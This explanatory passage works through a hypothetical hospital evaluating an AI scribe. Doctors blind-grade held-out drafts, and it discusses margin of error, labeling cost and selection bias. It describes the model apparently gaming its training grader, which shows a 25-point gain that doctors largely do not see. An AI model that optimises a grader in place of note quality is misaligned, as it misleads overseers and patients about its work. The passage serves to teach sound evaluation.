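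Suppose the hospital keeps 200 consultations out of training. For each one, the model writes a draft before training and another after, and doctors mark both without knowing which is which. The pass rate rises from 60% to 85% according to the training grader, but from 60% to 66% according to the doctors. With 200 drafts in each set, the margin of error on the doctors' figure is about seven percentage points, so the hospital can't be sure that the notes improved at all. But it can be confident that most of the grader's 25-point gain is not real. At ten minutes a draft, the marking takes about 67 hours of doctors' time.

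In a task like Bridgewater's, experts need to label each held-out document only once, because the same label applies to every later model. But a trained scribe writes different notes after each major change, so doctors have to mark the new ones. The hospital should also avoid using these marks to choose between many versions of the model. If it tries 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest mark, that mark will be too high through luck alone, and the hospital will need new consultations to measure how good the model is.
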